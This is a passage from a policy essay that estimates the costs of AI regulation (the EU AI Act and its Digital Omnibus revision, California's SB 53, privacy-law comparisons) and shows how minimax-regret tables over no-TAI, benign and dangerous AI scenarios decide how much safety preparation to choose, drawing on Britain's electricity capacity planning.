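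Privacy law is an imperfect guide to the cost of AI law. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so a modest compliance cost can make it not worth launching. The same cost would hardly affect a company training a frontier model, but it could easily stop a small firm from building a hiring tool on top of one.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data to predict what every power plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In a 2019 working paper with the same title, they had put it at about $12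 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

The published estimate of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out is roughly 0.1 to 0.25 percent of German output. This is the regret from the phase-out if none of the closed reactors would have had an accident, a scenario that corresponds to the no-TAI scenario in AI policy. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the phase-out is not justified even after allowing for accidents, unless policymakers greatly overestimate how likely or costly accidents are.

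The comparison shows that people replace a restricted technology with something else, which may be dangerous too. It is much less useful for estimating how much people would lose from restrictions on AI. Germany shut down working nuclear plants whose output was easy to value, and the power that replaced it killed people. If a government restricts AI, people will mostly go on using human labour and older software. Some would die as a result in a few fields, such as medicine, but usually people would lose only money and time.

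### How long rules last

The phase-out also lasted. Deschenes reports in *Out of phase* (2022) that 81 percent of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey, and that the government was still committed to closing the last three reactors in 2022, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He thinks the policy lasted partly because people remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

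Other restrictions have lasted longer. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. Engineers have since learned to make the boom much quieter, but the ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. In Britain, an 1865 law required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

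People remember these cases because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical rule lasts. Italy lifted its ban within a month, and the EU revised its AI law before most of it had taken effect. But there are reasons to expect AI rules to last in a no-TAI scenario. Firms that have already paid to comply benefit when the same costs keep rivals out, while customers don't know which products they are missing. The original fear would also be hard to disprove, because someone could always argue that transformative AI was ten years away.

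A government can limit the cost by giving a rule an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new vote. If legislators have a one-in-fifty chance of repealing a rule each year, it lasts 50 years on average. If these votes raise the chance to one in ten, the average falls to 10 years and the total recurring cost falls to a fifth.

### What AI laws cost

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law with official cost estimates. It has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission has since admitted that several of its cost estimates could be too low. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) puts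 the cost at about €29,300 a year for each system. If Europe had 100,000 high-risk systems, a guess for illustration, the total would be €2.9 billion a year, or 0.016 percent of EU output.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a revision known as the Digital Omnibus, and member states gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the duty to train staff in AI literacy, and between €68 million and €204 million came from the later deadlines.

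Dropping the training duty saves money every year, but a later deadline saves money only until it arrives, so a planner should treat these savings differently. Multiplying the full €429.5 million by the 74 years to 2100 would give nearly twice the real saving. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, similarly argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time.

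Most American estimates are for narrower rules. California's privacy agency estimated in 2025 that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules, the estimate fell to $143 million, largely because about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered no longer had to comply. So a rule's cost can depend more on how many firms it covers than on how strict it is.

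### Frontier models and everyday uses

Rules for frontier models and rules for all uses of AI differ in coverage in the same way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies its main duties only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on these duties, the total would be $200 million, less than a thousandth of a percent of American output.

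The table compares this with the other examples. Yearly costs are given as shares of the economy concerned, and the totals assume each rule lasts until 2100.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Total by 2100, as a share of one year's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties for ten frontier developers | 0.0007% | 0.05% |
| EU duties for 100,000 high-risk systems | 0.016% | 1.2% |
| A ban that reduces programmers' output by 6.4% | 0.13% | 9.5% |
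| An AI rule as costly as Germany's nuclear phase-out | 0.1% to 0.25% | 7% to 19% |
| Rules that block a tenth of AI's projected gain | up to 0.37% | 20% |

The top two rows cover only compliance, and strict frontier rules can cost far more than that by delaying progress. Suppose developers need a licence for each new model and each review takes six months. If they keep working on the next model during the review, all later progress is delayed by a single six-month period, which costs about 1.9 percent of one year's output under the delay formula. If they have to stop work during every review, the delays add up and the effect becomes closer to that of a long pause.

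A rule written for frontier developers can also come to cover everyone else as the price of computing falls. If that price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $130,000 in 2050. A law with a fixed computing threshold would by then cover universities and small firms. SB 53's revenue test exempts them from its main duties, but a threshold based on computing alone would need regular revision.

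Regulating only the uses has a different weakness, because it can make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who builds a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both invest in safety because a safer product earns more. Suppose that without regulation the developer raises safety to 1 and the specialist adds another 1, for a total of 2. A new rule then requires specialists to reach 1.8. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will pay to reach 1.8 anyway, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both can raise safety and leave both better off. The model is very simple, but it shows how a rule could have costs in a no-TAI scenario without improving safety.

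### What the rules are worth without transformative AI

Rules against AI-assisted fraud, discrimination and hacking keep their value in a no-TAI scenario. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. A rule that prevented 5% of those losses would save victims about $830 million a year. Part of this amount is a transfer from victims to criminals, but few planners would count the criminals' gains as a benefit.

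For other harms, a break-even calculation is more useful. If a company uses a high-risk hiring system to screen 10,000 applicants a year, the €29,300 cost of compliance is about €3 per applicant. The rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than €3 of harm per applicant on average. That seems plausible if the system would otherwise reject qualified people because of their sex or race, but not if the company would have tested for bias anyway. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal in most countries, so a planner should count only the harm that an AI rule prevents beyond existing law.

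Some benefits of regulation are hard to value in money. The EU revision added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). This ban costs legitimate businesses almost nothing. Italy's ban ended after OpenAI introduced age checks and let people object to the use of their data in training. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of a 32 percent loss does not subtract the value of that privacy.

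A rule whose benefits exceed its costs has a negative net cost, but regret is never below zero. Suppose a rule costs €3 billion a year and prevents €2 billion of harm. If the only alternative is no rule, adopting it has a regret of €1 billion. If it instead prevents €4 billion of harm, adopting it has no regret, and having no rule has a regret of €1 billion. Many rules against specific harmful uses could plausibly have benefits that exceed their costs. Licences for frontier models are less likely to, because most of the harm they are meant to prevent would never happen in a no-TAI scenario. Their main benefit there would be limiting the misuse of powerful but non-transformative models.

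### Precaution and its critics

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges governments to regulate AI's threat to human survival. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when harm may be grave and irreversible. They also argue that existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, don't address extinction. If they are right, the Act's costs are weak evidence of what the rules they want would cost.

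A long-standing objection, made most prominently by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that regulation has risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky choice also forbids regulating. Germany's coal deaths are an example. Defenders of precaution can reply that extinction is different because nobody could learn from it and recover. Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes. But a government applying it must still decide which catastrophes are realistic enough to act on, and critics of AI regulation often disagree about that.

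Bertomeu told the Olin Blog that Italy's regulator had acted without consulting the people affected, and that cost-benefit analysis should come before any such rule. Supporters of the AI Act can make the same procedural complaint about deregulation. Niestadt notes that the Commission prepared the 2025 revision without a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that they go well beyond technical changes, and objects to the delay and the loss of the literacy duty.

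The two sides also make opposite predictions about adoption. Critics expect compliance costs to slow the use of AI. Niestadt cites other scholars who describe the Act as guardrails rather than barriers and think clear rules could increase people's trust in AI and companies' confidence in using it. The privacy evidence doesn't settle this. Janßen and colleagues' model implies that the GDPR will reduce app use by 31 percent in the long run, but according to the University of Oxford reply, downloads rose by about 16 percent between late 2017 and late 2018. Downloads might have risen even faster without the law, so the increase is weak evidence for the trust argument, but it is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in the market. Once the high-risk rules apply, researchers could run a better test by comparing firms just inside and just outside the high-risk category.

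## Building the regret table and finding which scenarios decide it

A regret table has a row for each scenario and a column for each option. The estimated costs of pauses, spending and regulation go into the no-TAI and benign-TAI rows. The dangerous-TAI row also has to include the harm each option averts, which nobody can estimate with any precision. The following example therefore uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

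A government can choose any level of preparation x from 0 (none) to 1 (heavy), with 0.5 as moderate. Preparation costs 30x units. In the dangerous-TAI scenario, an unprepared world loses 100 units in a catastrophe, and preparation averts a share x of that loss, so the total loss is 100(1 − x) + 30x. In the no-TAI scenario there is no catastrophe, so the total loss is 30x.

| | None | Moderate | Heavy |
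| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, dangerous TAI | 100 | 65 | 30 |
| Loss, no TAI | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Regret, dangerous TAI | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Regret, no TAI | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Worst regret | 70 | 35 | 30 |

Heavy preparation wins narrowly, with a worst regret of 30. It still wins if the planner deletes the no-TAI row, because it then has no regret. But the deletion would change the result if heavy preparation cost 40 instead of 30. With both rows, the worst regrets would then be 60, 30 and 40, so moderate preparation would win. Without the no-TAI row, heavy preparation would still win.

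### Choosing any amount of preparation

Most preparation doesn't come in three sizes. A pause can last any number of months, and a budget can be any sum. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe and c the cost of full preparation. The best option in the dangerous scenario is full preparation, which loses c, so the regret from preparing by x is

L(1 − x) + cx − c = (L − c)(1 − x)

In the no-TAI scenario the regret is cx. As x rises, the first regret falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

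(L − c)(1 − x) = cx

L − c = Lx

x = 1 − c/L

With L = 100 and c = 30, the government should prepare at 0.7 of the full amount, and its regret is 21 in either scenario. Deleting the no-TAI row raises the choice from 0.7 to 1, so no-TAI is now a deciding scenario (one whose removal changes the choice). It wasn't one when the government had only three options, because moderate preparation was too far below heavy preparation for deleting the row to change the choice. A table with only a few options can fail to show how much the choice depends on one row.

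The formula assumes that the last tenth of the effort averts as much harm as the first. If returns diminish, the rule chooses less preparation. Suppose the part of the catastrophe that remains is (1 − x)² instead of 1 − x, so that half the effort averts three quarters of the harm. The rule then chooses a preparation level of about 0.47, with a worst regret of 14. Deleting the no-TAI row raises that level only to 0.85, because beyond that point further preparation costs more than the harm it averts, even in the dangerous scenario. The dangerous row alone therefore still limits preparation, though much more loosely.

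A planner who used probabilities would not choose 0.7 in the original example. Costs and benefits both grow in proportion to x, so expected cost is lowest with full preparation if the dangerous scenario has a probability above 30 percent, and with no preparation if the probability is below that. At exactly 30 percent, every amount has the same expected cost. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios in which no set of probabilities would lead a planner to choose the minimax-regret option. It is therefore risky to read a minimax-regret recommendation as an implied estimate of how likely TAI is.

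### Adding a benign-TAI row

Suppose the table also has a benign-TAI scenario, where preparation prevents no harm and delays large benefits. Full preparation costs 60 there, twice its cost in the no-TAI scenario.

| Regret | None | Moderate | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous TAI | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| No TAI | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Benign TAI | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Worst regret | 70 | 35 | 60 |

Moderate preparation has the smallest worst-case regret. If x can take any value, the worst-case regret is lowest when 70(1 − x) equals 60x, which gives x = 70/130, or about 0.54, and a regret of 32. Regret in the no-TAI scenario is then only 16, so deleting that row doesn't change the result. This holds whether the government has three options or a continuous range.

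Regret in the no-TAI and benign-TAI rows starts at zero and grows with x, so the row where it grows faster always has the larger regret. In a table like this one, the no-TAI scenario can therefore affect the choice only if preparation costs more there than in the benign scenario.

The hopeless scenario, where the catastrophe happens whether or not anyone prepares, has the same regrets as the no-TAI row, 30x, so it can replace that row. A planner who is certain TAI will arrive this century but thinks preparation might fail completely would therefore limit preparation as much as one who thinks TAI may never come.

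Adding a milder danger does not change the choice. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 50 instead of 100, the regret is 20(1 − x), which is below the regret in the original dangerous row for every amount short of full preparation. Adding a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 raises the choice from 0.54 to 0.94, even with the benign row in place. The choice therefore depends heavily on the worst scenario in the table, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

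### Which preparations the no-TAI row can limit

Pauses fit the three-row example well. On Bostrom's figures, a five-year pause in the benign scenario loses life worth about 50 years of output, while a pause loses at most a little over three years of output if no TAI arrives. The benign row therefore limits the pause, and the no-TAI row is irrelevant for most planners.

The no-TAI row may matter when preparation is paid for in cash. A safety programme that costs 1 percent of GDP a year takes the same share of output whether TAI turns out well or never comes, so full preparation might cost 30 in both rows. But if the government borrows the money abroad and repays it after benign TAI has made the country ten times richer, the repayment hurts much less. If each doubling of income adds equally to welfare, an extra dollar is then worth a tenth as much, and the cost in the benign-TAI row falls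 from 30 to 3. The no-TAI row then changes the chosen level of preparation, which is 0.7 with the row and about 0.96 without it.

That holds only for programmes that don't change the pace of AI progress. In the benign scenario, a programme that draws enough researchers and computing power out of capability research to set AI back a year does roughly a fifth of the harm of a five-year pause, and that harm far exceeds the programme's budget. The planner should then enter the programme in the table partly as a delay, and the benign scenario probably decides the result again.

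The cost of regulation depends on its form, since licences that stop work during each review act like a pause, while reporting duties cost very little in any row. The essay *Radical Optionality*, from LawAI, argues for low-cost measures. It says governments should build up the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to respond to TAI, and avoid overregulation in the short term. If full preparation of this sort cost 2 units in every scenario, the rule would set preparation at 0.98 of the full level. Deleting the no-TAI row would change nothing, because the benign row has the same cost, so whether to include the no-TAI scenario matters mostly for high-cost measures.

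### How few scenarios fix the answer

Two of the example's three rows were enough to determine the answer, and adding more rows wouldn't have increased the number needed. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that when a planner sets one adjustable quantity and the losses are convex, there are always two scenarios that by themselves give the same answer as the full set. A convex loss curve bends upwards or is straight, so it can't have two separate low points.

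To prove this, suppose the planner has found the amount of preparation with the smallest worst-case regret, and that this regret occurs in a scenario where preparation is wasted. Preparing slightly less would reduce the regret in that scenario. Since the planner is already at the best amount, there must be another scenario with equally high regret, which preparing less would not reduce. The first scenario rules out preparing more and the second rules out preparing less, so the planner would choose the same amount if these were the only two scenarios.

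Anderson and Zachary extend this to several quantities at once. A planner who sets both the length of a pause and the size of a safety budget can adjust the plan in more directions, so it can take three scenarios to rule out every improvement. With n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. So if a report uses fifty scenarios to set those two quantities, at least 47 of them could be removed together without changing its recommendation. They matter only if someone revises one to be more extreme than the scenarios that determine the recommendation.

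AI policy may not meet the condition on losses. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that weak regulation can make products less safe than no regulation. If so, a little preparation is worse than none in the dangerous scenario, while a lot is better than either. The loss then rises before it falls as preparation increases, so the proof no longer applies.

The limit also fails when the planner chooses from a list of separate projects, each of which either goes ahead or doesn't. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, and five scenarios. With all five rows in the table, minimax regret rejects every project, with a worst regret of 9. Removing any single row changes the choice:

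| Scenario removed | Projects chosen | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 9 |
| A | X and Y | 6 |
| B | X, Y and Z | 6 |
| C | X and Z | 8 |
| D | Y | 4 |
| E | Z | 8 |

The rule would recommend anything from one project to all three, depending on which scenario the planner forgot. A government deciding on a package of AI laws is closer to this case than to the one with a single adjustable quantity, so it can't assume that only a few of its scenarios matter.

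### Britain's electricity table

Britain has used minimax regret for more than ten years to decide how much electricity capacity to buy, and its experience shows what happens when two scenarios determine the answer. In 2015 National Grid, which then ran the electricity system, had to recommend how much capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, five main ones and 14 variants. For each, it added the cost of the capacity, £49,000 a year per megawatt, to the expected cost of shortages, £17,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers needed and didn't get.

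Zachary found that two of the 14 variants determined the result. One combined slow economic progress with low demand, and the other high consumer demand with a cold winter. These two alone gave an answer of 47.8 gigawatts (GW), regardless of what the other 17 scenarios contained. National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it considered only 19 possible amounts, one matched to each scenario, and that was the closest to 47.8 GW.

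The choice of rule made little difference that year. Weighting the five main scenarios equally gives 47.7 GW, and weighting all 19 equally gives 48.0 GW. Zachary explains that the 19 regret curves had nearly the same shape and were spread fairly evenly between the extremes, so the middle of the range was a sensible answer under either method. AI planners can't count on that, because the cost of a pause can differ by a factor of ten or more from one row to the next, and there is no reason to expect the scenarios to be evenly spaced.

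A government-appointed panel of experts reviews these recommendations each year. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's ECR* first suggested the rule because the analysis had produced a different answer for every scenario. A year later, the panel's *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015) supported the rule but objected to giving an extreme winter the same standing as the other scenarios. Britain's reliability standard allows an average of three hours of shortfall a year over the long run. That average already includes harsh winters, so the panel thought a separate row for one counted the same risk twice and led to buying too much capacity.

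National Grid replied that the standard is an average, so nine years without a shortfall followed by one with thirty hours would meet it, yet might hurt people far more than three hours every year. The panel answered that most of those thirty hours would be small shortfalls, which the operator could manage without cutting anyone off, and that cold weather gives some warning. It also accepted that weighting the scenarios by likelihood had not materially changed that year's recommendation.

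The same double counting could easily happen in an AI table. If the loss of 100 in the dangerous-TAI row already averages mild and terrible outcomes, adding a separate row for the terrible one would count it twice, and that row would decide the answer. But National Grid's reply is stronger for AI than for electricity, because nobody can manage an extinction in small pieces or recover from it.

By 2021 the extremes had moved further apart. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the National Grid ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2021* (2021) noted that the most pessimistic and most optimistic cases essentially determined the result. For the auction held four years ahead, the rule gave 44.1 GW, against 41.3 GW in the central forecast. At the £49,000 per megawatt used in 2015, the extra 2.8 GW would cost about £137 million a year. The main cause was a scenario in which many power stations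 failed to deliver their promised capacity.

Part of that scenario's severity came from a change in how the operator combined the risks of failure at different plants. The old method, which suits independent failures, took the square root of the sum of squares, so possible failures of 3 and 4 GW counted as 5 GW. The new method assumes that all the failures happen together and adds them, which gives 7 GW. An analyst building a dangerous-TAI row faces the same choice when combining, say, a cyberattack with an engineered pandemic, and readers of the final table would probably never notice which method the analyst had used.

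The panel also reported that omitting the two most severe scenarios of failed delivery from the table would have lowered its recommendation for the auction held one year ahead from 4.5 GW to 4.1 GW. It accepted the higher figure because it had no direct evidence for a lower one, but it worried about the cost to society of buying too much and asked for another look at those scenarios in the autumn.

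The operator has recently begun to replace some of its scenarios with statistical estimates, which leaves fewer rows in the table. In 2025 it added 0.4 GW by hand to the minimax-regret result for the year-ahead auction, to keep the level of caution that ministers had accepted before. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) supported the addition but described it as a sign of the method's limits. The operator added 0.4 GW again the next year, and the Panel's *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) called for a more formal way to set such premiums. Officials seem to have had a level of caution in mind all along. The extreme scenarios had apparently been supplying it, so when they were removed, the operator had to add it back openly.

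Anderson and Zachary propose the less drastic remedy of giving the list of scenarios some structure. The planner names a few core scenarios, attaches extreme versions to each, and requires that an extreme version be no more likely than its core. The rule then minimises the worst average regret that these limits on probability allow. For example, someone might start with a table containing only the dangerous and no-TAI rows and add an extreme no-TAI scenario in which full preparation costs 90, perhaps because a pause permanently slows growth. Under ordinary minimax regret, the chosen level of preparation falls from 0.7 to 0.44. Under the structured version, the extreme scenario can have at most half the weight of the pair, so the planner uses the average of the two no-TAI costs, 60, and chooses 0.54. The planner still has to decide which scenarios are core, but experts may find it easier to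 agree that one future is less likely than another than to agree on a number.

### Judging a pause and a spending programme together

Governments often assess measures one at a time, which can lead them to adopt too many if they use minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary show this with two identical projects whose costs add up. In an AI version of their example, with the numbers multiplied by ten, one project is a pause and the other is a spending programme. Each causes a regret of 30 if no TAI arrives, and leaving either one out causes a regret of 40 if TAI is dangerous. Judged alone, each project passes because 30 is less than 40.

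| Regret | Neither | One of them | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous TAI | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| No TAI | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Worst regret | 80 | 40 | 60 |

If the two measures are judged together, the rule implies that a government should adopt only one, and it can be either. Their regrets add up within a scenario, so adopting both leads to a regret of 60 if no TAI arrives, while adopting just one limits the possible regret to 40.

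The effect grows with the number of measures. Suppose there are ten, and adopting each one causes a regret of 3 if no TAI arrives, while omitting it causes a regret of 4 if TAI is dangerous. Ten committees that each assessed one measure would approve all ten, for a worst regret of 30. A single committee assessing them together would approve six, for a worst regret of 18. So minimax regret limits the total number of safety measures only if someone puts them all in one table.

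The effects of real safety measures don't simply add up. A pause and safety research may each achieve little without the other, since research takes time and a pause helps only if researchers use it. Suppose either measure alone reduces the dangerous-TAI regret only from 80 to 70, while the two together reduce it to zero. Each measure fails when judged alone, because it risks a regret of 30 to save 10. But the worst regret is 80 with neither measure, 70 with one and 60 with both, so the government should adopt both. Assessing them separately would then lead to too little preparation. In either case, the government needs columns for combinations of measures.

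### Options that nobody picks

A losing option can change the choice among the others. In the table with three scenarios, moderate preparation won with a worst regret of 35. Suppose we add a fourth option, a large subsidy to speed up AI. It gains 45 units in the benign scenario, wastes 20 if no TAI arrives, and raises the loss in the dangerous scenario to 150. Its worst regret is 120, so it cannot win. But it is now the best option in the benign scenario, which adds 45 to the regret of every other option there.

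| Regret | None | Moderate | Heavy | Subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous TAI | 70 | 35 | 0 | 120 |
| No TAI | 0 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Benign TAI | 45 | 75 | 105 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 70 | 75 | 105 | 120 |

The choice moves from moderate preparation to none. This is reasonable if the subsidy is really available, because a government that prepares in a benign world then gives up more than anyone had realised. But people can also invent options to change the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if it is the single best in at least one scenario. A company that wanted no regulation, or a campaign that wanted a ban, could propose something extreme that it never expected a government to adopt. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which reduces the effect of a single decoy.

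### A check for any regret table

Anyone who has a regret table can find out what it depends on without knowing how its author built it. Delete one row, work out the regrets that remain, and see whether the recommended option changes. Put the row back and do the same with the next. These are the results for the invented example with three scenarios:

| Rows deleted | Choice among three options | Choice of any amount |
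| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Moderate | 0.54 |
| Dangerous TAI | None | 0 |
| No TAI | Moderate | 0.54 |
| Benign TAI | Heavy | 0.7 |
| No TAI and benign TAI | Heavy | 1 |

The last line is there because deleting rows one at a time can miss the combined effect of similar rows. If two rows are nearly the same, removing just one has little effect. A table that listed the stall, ordinary-growth and late versions of the no-TAI scenario separately might give the same result after any single deletion, but a different one if all three were deleted. So it is worth deleting similar rows as a group, especially all the rows in which preparation is wasted.

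Adding an option halfway between the recommended one and each of its neighbours before starting also helps, since a coarse list can hide a change. Deleting each losing column in turn will expose any decoy, a losing option that changes which one wins. If deleting a row changes the choice, that row deserves the closest reading, starting with where its numbers came from and whether its author would defend it as a real possibility.
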